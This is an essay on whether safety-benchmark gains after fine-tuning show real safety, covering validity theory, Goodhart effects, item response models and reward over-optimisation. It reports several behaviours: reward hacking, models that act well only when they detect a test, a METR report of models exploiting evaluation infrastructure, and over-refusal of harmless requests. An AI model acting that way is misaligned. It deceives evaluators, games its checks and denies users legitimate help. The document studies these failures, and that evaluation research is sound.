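# The validity of safety benchmark gains after fine-tuning

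## Safety training, benchmark scores and what validity means

A large language model first learns to predict text, which does little to determine which requests it will carry out. Safety fine-tuning is further training that developers use to make the model refuse harmful requests, answer truthfully or otherwise behave more safely. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts, called items, with a rule for scoring the responses. Developers commonly run the same benchmark before and after fine-tuning, and the score gain is the second score minus the first. Concluding from a gain that the model has become safer requires a further inference. Specialists in educational and psychological testing, who have long had to interpret the rising scores of coached pupils, have a developed theory of when such inferences hold.

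### How training and scoring work

Safety fine-tuning mostly relies on three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair prompts with the responses they want, such as a harmful request with a refusal, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. In preference training, people or another model choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scorer rewards or penalises each, and training makes the rewarded kinds more frequent. Developers often combine these methods. All of them push the model towards whatever the examples, choices or rewards favour, which may be safety or something that only resembles it in the training data.

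HarmBench is a set of 400 prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. Roughly half are direct harmful requests, a quarter embed the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter are requests to reproduce copyrighted text. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the public leaderboard HELM Safety uses it. The model under test responds to every prompt, and two other language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rate each response on a five-point scale. HELM Safety averages the two ratings for each response, then averages across all prompts to get the HarmBench score. It then averages this score with the results from four other datasets to produce a single figure.

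Stewart and colleagues used a stricter rule for their own analysis, under which a response passes only if both judges give it full marks. The 81 models on the leaderboard passed an average of 67% of the items by this rule. A more lenient rule would give a higher figure for the same responses. A benchmark score therefore depends on the prompts, the judges and the scoring rule as well as on the model.

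It also depends on what else stands in the prompt. In zero-shot testing the prompt holds the task and no solved examples:

> Label the request "safe" or "unsafe".  
> Request: how to open a neighbour's locked door. Label:

In few-shot testing a few solved examples come first:

> Request: how to sharpen a knife. Label: safe. Request: how to poison a dog. Label: unsafe.  
> Request: how to open a neighbour's locked door. Label:

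A few-shot prompt for a benchmark of harmful requests would typically contain example requests followed by refusals, so the model can already see from the prompt what the evaluator wants.

### Four accounts of validity

An evaluator can observe whether a model refused a given prompt, but has to infer its tendency to refuse harmful requests from many responses. Such a tendency is a construct, the trait that a test is meant to measure. For AI evaluation, *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes constructs from criteria, which can be measured directly. Accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. The paper also gives the definition of validity that the American professional bodies for educational and psychological testing endorse, "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations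 of test scores" for the proposed uses. Not every theorist accepts this definition, and the disagreements matter for safety benchmarks.

The idea of construct validity came from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test-makers should investigate before publishing a test. Test-makers could already correlate scores with a criterion, such as later success in a job, or show that the items fairly sampled a defined body of content. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) dealt with qualities that no criterion or body of content adequately defines. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws (often only statistical ones) that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe.

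Their worked example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test could equally measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Its correlations with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68) suggest anxiety, and its negligible correlations with social class and vocational aim are evidence against ambition. A network for refusal would contain similar predictions. A model with a stronger tendency to refuse harmful requests should also refuse them in new wordings, and it should not become more likely to refuse harmless ones.

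Cronbach and Meehl also discussed coaching, the closest thing in their paper to fine-tuning, using a distinction from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves a pupil's intellectual functioning in school, a test whose scores rise with the coaching is a valid measure of that functioning. The test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if scores rise when coaching improves test-taking but not schoolwork. Because scores rise in both cases, an examiner has to look at the schoolwork to tell which one occurred.

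Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the meaning of scores and not to the test itself, because scores depend on who responds and in what setting as well as on the items. This complicates before-and-after comparisons, because the same interpretation of a model's benchmark score can be sound before fine-tuning and unsound afterwards, even though the benchmark has not changed.

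Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test misses important parts of the construct, as a refusal benchmark would if it contained only blunt, one-sentence requests. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. It can make a test too easy for some people or too hard, as a history test can be for poor readers. Messick's examples of tests that are too easy are a comprehension test on a passage some readers already know well and a sight-reading test on a piece some musicians have practised. Likewise, the score of a model fine-tuned on a benchmark's prompts would be, in his phrase, "invalidly high".

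He conceded that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Refusal raises a similar dispute. A model may need some knowledge of chemistry to see that a request for a synthesis route is dangerous, and whether that knowledge is part of the tendency to refuse harmful requests depends on how one defines the tendency.

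Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned validation into the checking of an argument. The evaluator writes out every inference between the responses and the final conclusion, with its assumptions, and then judges how plausible each one is. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, lists four inferences, which apply to a refusal benchmark as follows:

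| Inference | What the evaluator assumes |
|---|---|
| Scoring | A "pass" from the judge means that the response really was safe |
| Generalisation | These prompts stand in for the others that the test could have contained |
| Extrapolation | Performance on the test reflects behaviour with real users |
| Implications | The result is good enough to justify a decision, such as release |

Stronger claims need more evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a model that succeeds on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This success is decent evidence that the model can solve textbook linear algebra, but very little evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

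Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that most of this missed the point. For them, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This definition makes validity a property of the test again, and makes it depend on what exists and what it causes rather than on the weight of evidence. They concluded that validation research should study the process by which the attribute affects the scores, rather than the attribute's relations with other attributes, which Cronbach and Meehl had told researchers to study.

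Suppose that scores on a refusal benchmark agree closely with scores on a second refusal test and are unrelated to how often models refuse harmless requests. Cronbach and Meehl would count this as support, since the network's predictions came true. Borsboom and colleagues would reply that it leaves open whether any single trait in the models produces the passes. Stewart and colleagues tested this for HarmBench using item response theory, which uses statistical models to predict success on an item from an unobserved trait and the item's properties. They found that several traits predicted the leaderboard models' responses far better than one did. If that is right, the HarmBench total is not a valid measure of a tendency to refuse harmful requests in the sense of Borsboom and colleagues, though it may still be useful for ranking models. Kane's approach would still allow the total to be used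 to show that one model passes more of these prompts than another, because a modest claim needs less support. Stewart and colleagues also accept that narrower claims about particular behaviours can still be valid.

Messick would probably have started with the copyright prompts, which make up a quarter of the test. If the construct is refusal to help with dangerous acts, a model's readiness to reproduce a novel adds irrelevant variance to the scores. If the construct is compliance with a developer's usage policy, a test without such prompts would be too narrow. Cronbach and Meehl described this kind of disagreement between one researcher who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The evidence that persuades one of them that a test measures aggressiveness persuades the other that it does not.

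The accounts also differ on consequences. Suppose a regulator makes release depend on a model's refusal score, and developers respond with models that refuse patients' questions about medication. Messick would include this side effect in the evaluation of validity itself. Kane held that bad consequences can make a use of scores unacceptable without necessarily overturning the interpretation it relies on. Under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the side effect has no bearing on whether the test measures refusal.

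Kane's version is the easiest to use for judging a score gain, because an evaluator can look for the weak inference without first settling what kind of thing refusal is. But the condition of Borsboom and colleagues still applies when someone concludes from the gain that a trait has changed. That conclusion requires evidence, among other things, that the trait exists and plays a role in producing the scores.

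### Goodhart's and Campbell's observations

Both "laws" that people cite about measures and targets began as remarks about public policy. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, made his in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Economists had estimated statistical relations between the stock of money and quantities such as income and interest rates, and the authorities hoped to use them to guide policy. Goodhart observed that such relations tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities.

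In the mid-1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about how governments evaluate social programmes. He argued that the more officials rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where private contractors who were paid according to pupils' test results had taught the answers to specific items on the final test.

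A developer can weaken a benchmark's validity without any dishonesty, by training on prompts like those in the benchmark or by keeping whichever training run scored highest on it. This is usually called a Goodhart effect, in which optimising a measure weakens its link to the goal. In *Machine Psychometrics*, a paper from the company Evolutionairy AI, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue, without experiments on this point, that the benchmark ends up measuring familiarity with its own structure. They suggest that one symptom is a model that refuses a harmful request but complies after a minor rewording.

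### An invented example: model M

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a language model, M, zero-shot on a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, and a judge model marks each response as a pass or a fail. M passes 280 prompts (70%) before safety fine-tuning and 368 (92%) after it. The score rises by 22 percentage points, and the number of failures falls from 120 to 32.

At least seven explanations fit these figures:

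- M behaves more safely. It declines harmful requests from users as well as from evaluators, and still helps with harmless ones.
- M refuses almost everything. Every prompt in this benchmark is harmful, so a model that refused all requests whatsoever would score 100%.
- The fine-tuning data contained the benchmark's prompts, or close copies of them, and M has learned what to do with those in particular.
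- M has become more capable in general. It now sees through disguised requests that it used to misread, while its tendency to refuse what it recognises as harmful is the same as before.
- The scoring is at fault. The judge might pass any response that opens with an apology, including one that goes on to supply the instructions.
- M picks up signs that it is being tested, such as the stock phrasing of benchmark prompts, and responds differently when they are absent.
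- Chance produced some of the difference. Another 400 prompts, or a second set of responses from M to the same ones, would have given somewhat different percentages.

Several of these can be true at once. Of the 88 additional passes, 50 might come from safer behaviour, 25 from prompts that were in M's training data and 13 from a lenient judge, and the score would still be 92%. The 88 is also a net figure, so M could have passed 100 prompts that it used to fail and failed 12 that it used to pass.

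## How training against a score separates it from behaviour

Item response theory can express two of the possible explanations for M's gain, safer behaviour and familiarity with the test, in one equation.

### Trait and familiarity in one equation

The two-parameter model, one of the standard models in item response theory, gives the probability that a language model passes an item as

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

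The symbol θ stands for the latent trait, here the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Its scale is arbitrary, and psychometricians usually put zero at the average of the group they tested. The item's difficulty, b, is the level of the trait at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions would have a low b, and the same request inside a screenplay would have a higher one. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply the item separates models with θ above b from models with θ below it. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. σ(0) is 0.5, and σ(2) is about 0.88.

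In this equation, two models with the same θ always have the same chance of passing an item. That stops being true if developers have trained one of them on the item itself, on a paraphrase of it or on many prompts in the same style. An extra term allows for this:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b) + δ)

The new term, δ, is the advantage a model has on this item for reasons other than the trait. It is zero for a model with no special preparation. It represents the familiarity that worried Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin.

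A test of three items, each with a = 1, shows why the total score cannot separate θ from δ. The table gives the probability of passing each item before fine-tuning and after each of two kinds of change.

| Item difficulty (b) | Before (θ = 0) | Trait rises (θ = 1) | Trait unchanged, hardest item familiar (θ = 0, δ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
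| Expected passes | 1.50 | 2.11 | 2.11 |

The expected score rises by the same amount whether the model's trait rose or the model only learned the hardest item. Only a rise in the trait would also improve its performance on a fourth, unseen item.

Measurement invariance rules out the last column. It holds when models with equal levels of the trait have equal chances of passing each item, whatever their group or stage of training. In the equation, a, b and δ must be the same before and after fine-tuning, so only θ can change the score. Training on test-like items breaks this condition by raising δ. In the last column, the chance of passing the hardest item rises from 27% to 88% even though θ stays at zero.

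If δ rises on some items and not on others, the pattern of passes may reveal the increase. But if training raises δ on every item in proportion to that item's a, the pass probabilities are exactly those a higher θ would produce, and no one can distinguish the two cases from the benchmark results alone.

### Three kinds of pressure on a benchmark

Training can separate a score from behaviour most directly when the training data resemble the test. Such training can raise θ as well as δ, since practice in refusing harmful requests may carry over to new ones. Similarity between the training data and the benchmark therefore makes a gain harder to interpret, but does not prove that it is empty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, reports repeated warnings that exposure to a benchmark can make a model seem to generalise better than it does.

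Developers also use benchmarks to choose between checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in training, and between settings such as the learning rate. This selection does not change the candidates, but it favours those that happen to have a high δ or scored well by chance, as well as those that are safer.

Choosing which benchmarks to report changes the evidence readers see without changing the model or its scores. Suppose fine-tuning had no effect, and the gains on ten benchmarks were independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of the ten would average about 3 points, and a developer who published only that one would appear to have made progress. Readers therefore need to know how many benchmarks the developer ran, as well as how many checkpoints it compared.

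### Four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy is the goal plus some noise. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of twenty checkpoints selects for luck as well as for safety, so that checkpoint's score will usually overstate its safety. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because no proxy is exact.

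In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary models, those that refuse more harmful requests may well be safer, but a developer who trains for a 100% refusal rate may end up with a model that also refuses to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife. The relationship can fail because it was only a rough approximation, or because it really is different at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they involve a sharp change in behaviour.

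Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, whereas selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal kinds. For example, a model's refusals often begin with an apology, so apologies and refusals are correlated. If developers train the model to apologise, a careless judge will pass more of its responses, even though what follows the apology is unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills when those skills partly explain the correlation between two tests. The training is likely to weaken that correlation. Pupils may be no worse off, but further training of this kind becomes less and less related to what the teacher wanted to improve.

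Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. If a regulator approves models based on a refusal benchmark, a company with an unsafe model has a reason to train it on the test. The other party could also be the model, if it recognised tests and behaved well only during them. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which advanced models exploited the evaluation infrastructure or visible test cases instead of doing the intended task. They treat these cases as examples from particular set-ups that cannot be used to estimate how common the behaviour is.

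*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online commentary on an earlier version of the classification, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional kind does not resemble anything in Goodhart's original law. The second objection seems fair, because Goodhart described relationships that break down, whereas in the regressional case the score only overstates the goal by a predictable amount. The labels are also hard to apply in practice. If a model fails reworded items, it may have learned the old wording, or training may have pushed it outside the range in which the score was informative. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that a symptom alone does not identify the kind of effect, so an evaluator needs evidence of the mechanism.

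### How much a selected score should shrink

The regressional effect is the only one of the four that an evaluator can correct with a simple formula. Suppose the developer chose the fine-tuned M, which scored 92%, from a batch of checkpoints whose scores averaged 82%. Each checkpoint's observed score is X = T + E, where T is the average it would get over many equivalent versions of the test and E is the difference due to luck on this version.

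Assume that T and E are independent and normally distributed, and that E averages zero. For normal variables, the best prediction of T from X is a straight line through the averages, with slope Cov(T, X)/Var(X). Because E is independent of T, the covariance is simply Var(T), and Var(X) is Var(T) + Var(E). This gives

expected T = μ + r(X − μ), with r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

where μ is the average of the batch. The slope r is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between checkpoints. If T has a standard deviation of 4 points and E one of 2 points, which is roughly the sampling error of a 400-item test at this pass rate, then r = 16/20 = 0.8. M's 10-point lead shrinks to an expected 8 points. On a fresh version of the test, M should score about 90%, and its expected gain from fine-tuning is 20 points rather than 22.

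Searching more checkpoints increases the exaggeration, but it also finds better ones. With these figures, the highest-scoring of 5 checkpoints would on average score 5.2 points above the mean but be only 4.2 points better. The highest-scoring of 100 would on average score 11.2 points above the mean and be 9.0 points better.

The correction removes only luck. If every version of the test uses the same stock phrasing, and M has learned to refuse whenever that phrasing appears, the advantage is part of T. So the 8 points measure performance on tests like this one, and some of them may still come from δ.

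### Why rare, large errors are worse

Normally distributed errors are rarely large, so a very high score usually reflects some luck and a good deal of real quality. Suppose that a fault in the scoring software affects one checkpoint in a thousand and passes every response, giving that checkpoint 100%. Under the same assumptions, a checkpoint that scores 92% is still expected to be about 8 points better than average, but one that scores 100% is expected to be less than 1 point better, because its score is about 35 times more likely to come from the fault than from a good checkpoint with ordinary luck.

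A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A score that cannot exceed 100% has no such tail, but rare, large errors have a similar effect within its range. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the effect of keeping only candidates that score above a threshold and raising that threshold without limit. If the score's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of the surviving candidates returns to the average of all candidates.

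El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between score and goal becomes negative among the top scores. The outcome can be worse if the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, constructed a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and optimising the score drives the goal to its minimum.

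### Reward model over-optimisation

The best-known experiments on this problem concern reward models. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then use it to score a language model's outputs during training. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, much as a benchmark is a proxy for safety. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how real quality changes as a language model is optimised more strongly for a high reward.

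"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which were used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The study then optimised against a proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score serves as the reward. The gold model scored the results but was not used in the optimisation.

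As optimisation increased, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. Gao and colleagues expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. The gold score R, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

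Here α sets the initial benefit and β the rate at which it erodes. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers fitted this curve to data with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Adding a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at any given distance and only had the same effect as stopping earlier, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

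They also proved the shrinkage formula given above and used it to interpret the curves. If independent, normally distributed noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, but it did not. They attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn from its training data that longer answers are better and then reward answers that are far too long. They thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial effects and cautioned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones.

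The gold model made these measurements affordable, but they show only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not any gap between the gold model and what people really want. If people had preferred responses that only looked correct, the gold model would have learned the same preference, and such responses would have counted as improvements. Real human judgement may also differ from a proxy in ways that another reward model does not.

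*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have since found the same pattern with other training methods and model sizes. It also describes work in which retraining the reward model with fresh human feedback slowed over-optimisation, though each round helped less than the last. This agrees with a calculation by Gao and colleagues, in which the benefit of k rounds grows only with the logarithm of k.

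In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. The five-hundredfold increase in data raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Letting K grow faster than log M therefore risks over-optimisation. The formula fitted their results well, although log M without the square root fitted nearly as well in several tests. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences.

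*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used pairs of short stories to compare language-model judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on a fixed test set. But when the judges supplied the training signal for other models, the models trained with direct judges reached higher peak ratings from the gold model in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one of these, the model trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, while its counterpart peaked at 961.

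The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the result. The gold model was trained on Reddit votes, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a judge that is accurate on a fixed set of responses will stay accurate once developers train a model to score well on it.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, but none for correct answers. The reward rose steadily, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%, largely because responses grew until they hit the length limit, often before reaching the answer line. The model was right on 66% of the roughly 35 questions it still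 answered, compared with 56% of those it answered before training, but 35 questions are too few to show that its legal ability survived. In the equation above, a large negative δ on every item could account for most of the fall in accuracy without any change in θ. Sahoo and Shenk deliberately designed a poor reward, so the study shows how such a failure happens but provides little evidence of how often it does.

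### When a proxy stays useful

A proxy can overstate progress and still be worth optimising. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, stopping before true quality peaked would still have produced a better model than the original. Some theoretical results describe conditions under which the improvement never reverses. Kwa and colleagues show that if the proxy's error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty on KL divergence lets the best policy reach any level of quality. They found that existing reward models' scores for sampled responses looked mostly light-tailed, but doubted that the errors were independent of quality.

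Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence condition for the case where the goal G and the discrepancy D between score and goal are jointly normal. At high scores, the expected value of the goal then rises in proportion to the score, with slope

(Var(G) + Cov(G, D)) / (Var(G) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(G, D))

With no covariance, this is the shrinkage factor again, and a goal variance of 16 and a discrepancy variance of 4 give 0.8. If safer checkpoints also have more inflated scores, with a covariance of 2 for example, the slope is 0.75. The slope is always positive when the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" Goodhart's law because the goal keeps improving as the score rises, even though the correlation between score and goal among the very top scorers shrinks towards zero. The checkpoints at the top of a ranking can therefore be much safer than the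 rest, while their order within that group is a poor guide to which is safest.

If the discrepancy varies more than the goal, the slope can turn negative. With variances of 4 for the goal and 16 for the discrepancy, and a covariance of −6, the slope is −0.25. A checkpoint that scores 10 points above average would then be expected to be 2.5 points less safe than average. This could happen if the checkpoints differed more in familiarity with the test than in safety, and those most familiar with it were the least safe.

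All of these guarantees assume that the relationship between score, goal and error was fixed before optimisation began. This is reasonable when a developer uses a benchmark to choose among ten checkpoints, none of them trained on anything like it. Training on benchmark-like prompts changes that relationship, so a reliability of 0.8 measured before training does not guarantee that later scores are equally reliable.

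## State the claim and check what the benchmark measures

An evaluator has to decide what M's gain should prove before correcting it for luck or looking for signs of familiarity. The developer could cite the rise from 70% to 92% to claim that M refuses more of these 400 prompts, that M refuses harmful requests more reliably, or that M is safer. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

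### Three claims from one score gain

Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether a claim concerns a criterion or a construct, and whether the test measures it directly. One of their examples is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. If a model does well on GPQA, the claim that it can answer questions of this kind mainly requires checking that the set covers the subjects properly and that the result holds in other settings. The claim that it can answer scientific questions in general requires evidence that GPQA scores predict other results, such as marks in real graduate exams. A claim about general reasoning requires the most support, including evidence that the test measures reasoning rather than specialist knowledge or memorised answers.

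"M refuses more of these 400 prompts" is a claim about a criterion, and the benchmark measures it directly. The evaluator has to check that the judge scored the responses correctly, that both runs used the same prompt format and settings, and that the difference would appear again if the runs were repeated. Contaminated training data would not make the claim false, because a model that refuses more of the prompts only because it memorised them still refuses more of them.

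The claim "M refuses harmful requests more reliably" includes requests that nobody has tried on M, so the developer has to say which requests it covers. If it covers only single English messages that ask for help with fraud, it still concerns a criterion, and M's refusal rate on a fresh sample of such messages would be good evidence. Most people who make the claim probably mean a general tendency, which is a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues would then want evidence that the passes form the pattern such a tendency would produce, and that the score agrees with other tests of refusal. The score also should not just reflect something else, such as general ability or a readiness to refuse everything.

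The claim "M is safer" covers harms that have little to do with refusal, such as false medical advice or damage a model does while operating someone's computer. Some of these harms may increase while others decrease. To support the claim, the developer therefore needs more than a refusal benchmark can provide, including a list of harms, evidence on each, and a view of how much each one matters.

If the evidence for a broad claim is missing, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend making a narrower one instead of discarding the result. They also recommend requiring stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater. A claim about a model's reasoning needs less support if people will use the model for puzzle games than if they will use it for medical triage.

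### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

Few benchmark papers supply the evidence that the broader claims need. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the papers behind 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", to be contested.

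Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader cannot easily tell whether a difference of a few points between two models is larger than chance would produce. Evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to appeared in 53% of the papers, a generous count that includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones.

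The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and only 8% of the papers concerned alignment, the category closest to safety.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% tested only for risks the designers had specified in advance, and 68% relied on isolated single-turn exchanges, in which the model answers one message. A model could pass every item in a single-turn test and still give in to a user who persists for ten messages. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative rather than precise, but moderate coding errors would not remove an imbalance this large.

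They also found that 79% of the benchmarks used a pass or fail rate as their main or only measure. Just 36 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues object that people often treat resistance to particular prompts as general safety. As a partial remedy, they suggest multiplying each category's failure rate by how often real users make that kind of request.

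The suggestion makes a considerable difference to M. Suppose half of its 400 prompts concern weapons and half concern fraud, and that real users ask for help with weapons in 1 message out of 10,000 and with fraud in 1 out of 100. Before fine-tuning, M failed 80 of the 200 weapons prompts and 40 of the 200 fraud prompts. Afterwards it fails 4 and 28. If it fails at the same rates with real users, the expected numbers of failures are as follows:

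| | Benchmark failures before | Benchmark failures after | Failures per million messages before | Failures per million messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 80 | 4 | 40 | 2 |
| Fraud | 40 | 28 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Total | 120 | 32 | 2,040 | 1,402 |

Failures on the benchmark fall by 73%, but expected failures in use fall by only 31%, because most of the improvement is in a category users rarely ask about. But if a failure on weapons does a thousand times as much harm as a failure on fraud, expected harm falls by 92%. The developer cannot say how much safer M has become without choosing how to weight these harms, and the benchmark results cannot determine that weighting.

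### Does one trait lie behind the HarmBench score?

Claiming that M refuses harmful requests more reliably means treating the number of passes as a sign of one underlying tendency. If that is right, knowing whether an item is a blunt request or part of a story should not help predict whether a model passes it, once we know the model's θ and the item's difficulty and discrimination.

Stewart and colleagues analyzed the responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items and found that the benchmark mixes several traits. They hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted several item response models to the rest and used each to predict the hidden responses, repeating this with five different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability a prediction gave to the actual response, so lower is better. Models pass 67% of items, and predicting a 67% chance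 of a pass every time would score about 0.63.

The best model with one trait reached 0.322, which means it typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 72%. A model with three traits, one each for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, reached 0.258, or about 77%, and did better on all five splits. A single trait therefore accounts for much of the pattern, but the kind of request clearly matters too.

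The 0.322 used for comparison comes from a one-trait model that also gives each item a minimum chance of passing, however low the trait. The two-parameter model from the previous section did much worse, at 0.470, and was also worse than a simpler version in which every item has the same discrimination (0.330). Because the two-parameter model includes that simpler version as a special case, its poor result probably reflects the difficulty of fitting it to so few models. Comparing 0.470 with 0.258 would therefore exaggerate the case against a single trait.

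The number of traits is less certain. A version with seven traits, one for each of HarmBench's subject categories, predicted about as well as the three-trait version (0.255) but needed more parameters. Stewart and colleagues conclude only that one trait is too few.

Across models, estimated levels for direct and embedded requests correlate at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlates at 0.45 with direct requests and 0.60 with embedded ones. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that never memorised a novel will pass an item asking for its text even if it has no tendency to refuse.

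If the copyright items caused the whole problem, removing them would leave a test of one trait. Stewart and colleagues removed them and fitted new models to the remaining items, which numbered just under 300. The two-trait model still predicted better than the one-trait model on all five splits, with an average log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. But this difference of 0.015 is less than a quarter of the difference in the full test. Both new models were two-parameter models, so a one-trait model with a minimum chance of passing might have closed some of the gap. Stewart and colleagues do not claim that direct and embedded requests involve two distinct tendencies. The embedded items might share a source of error, for example if the judges find long responses harder to score.

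A developer can respond to these results by reporting the parts of a gain separately. If M's benchmark had HarmBench's composition, its 88 additional passes might be distributed like this:

| Type of prompt | Number | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 200 | 150 | 195 |
| Request in a longer scenario | 100 | 70 | 73 |
| Copyrighted text | 100 | 60 | 100 |

M would have become much better at refusing blunt requests and withholding protected text, but would have barely improved on dangerous requests placed in a longer scenario. The total of 92% does not show this difference.

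Stewart and colleagues' results describe this group of models, many of which come from the same developers and share training methods. A different group of models or pair of judges could produce a different structure.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

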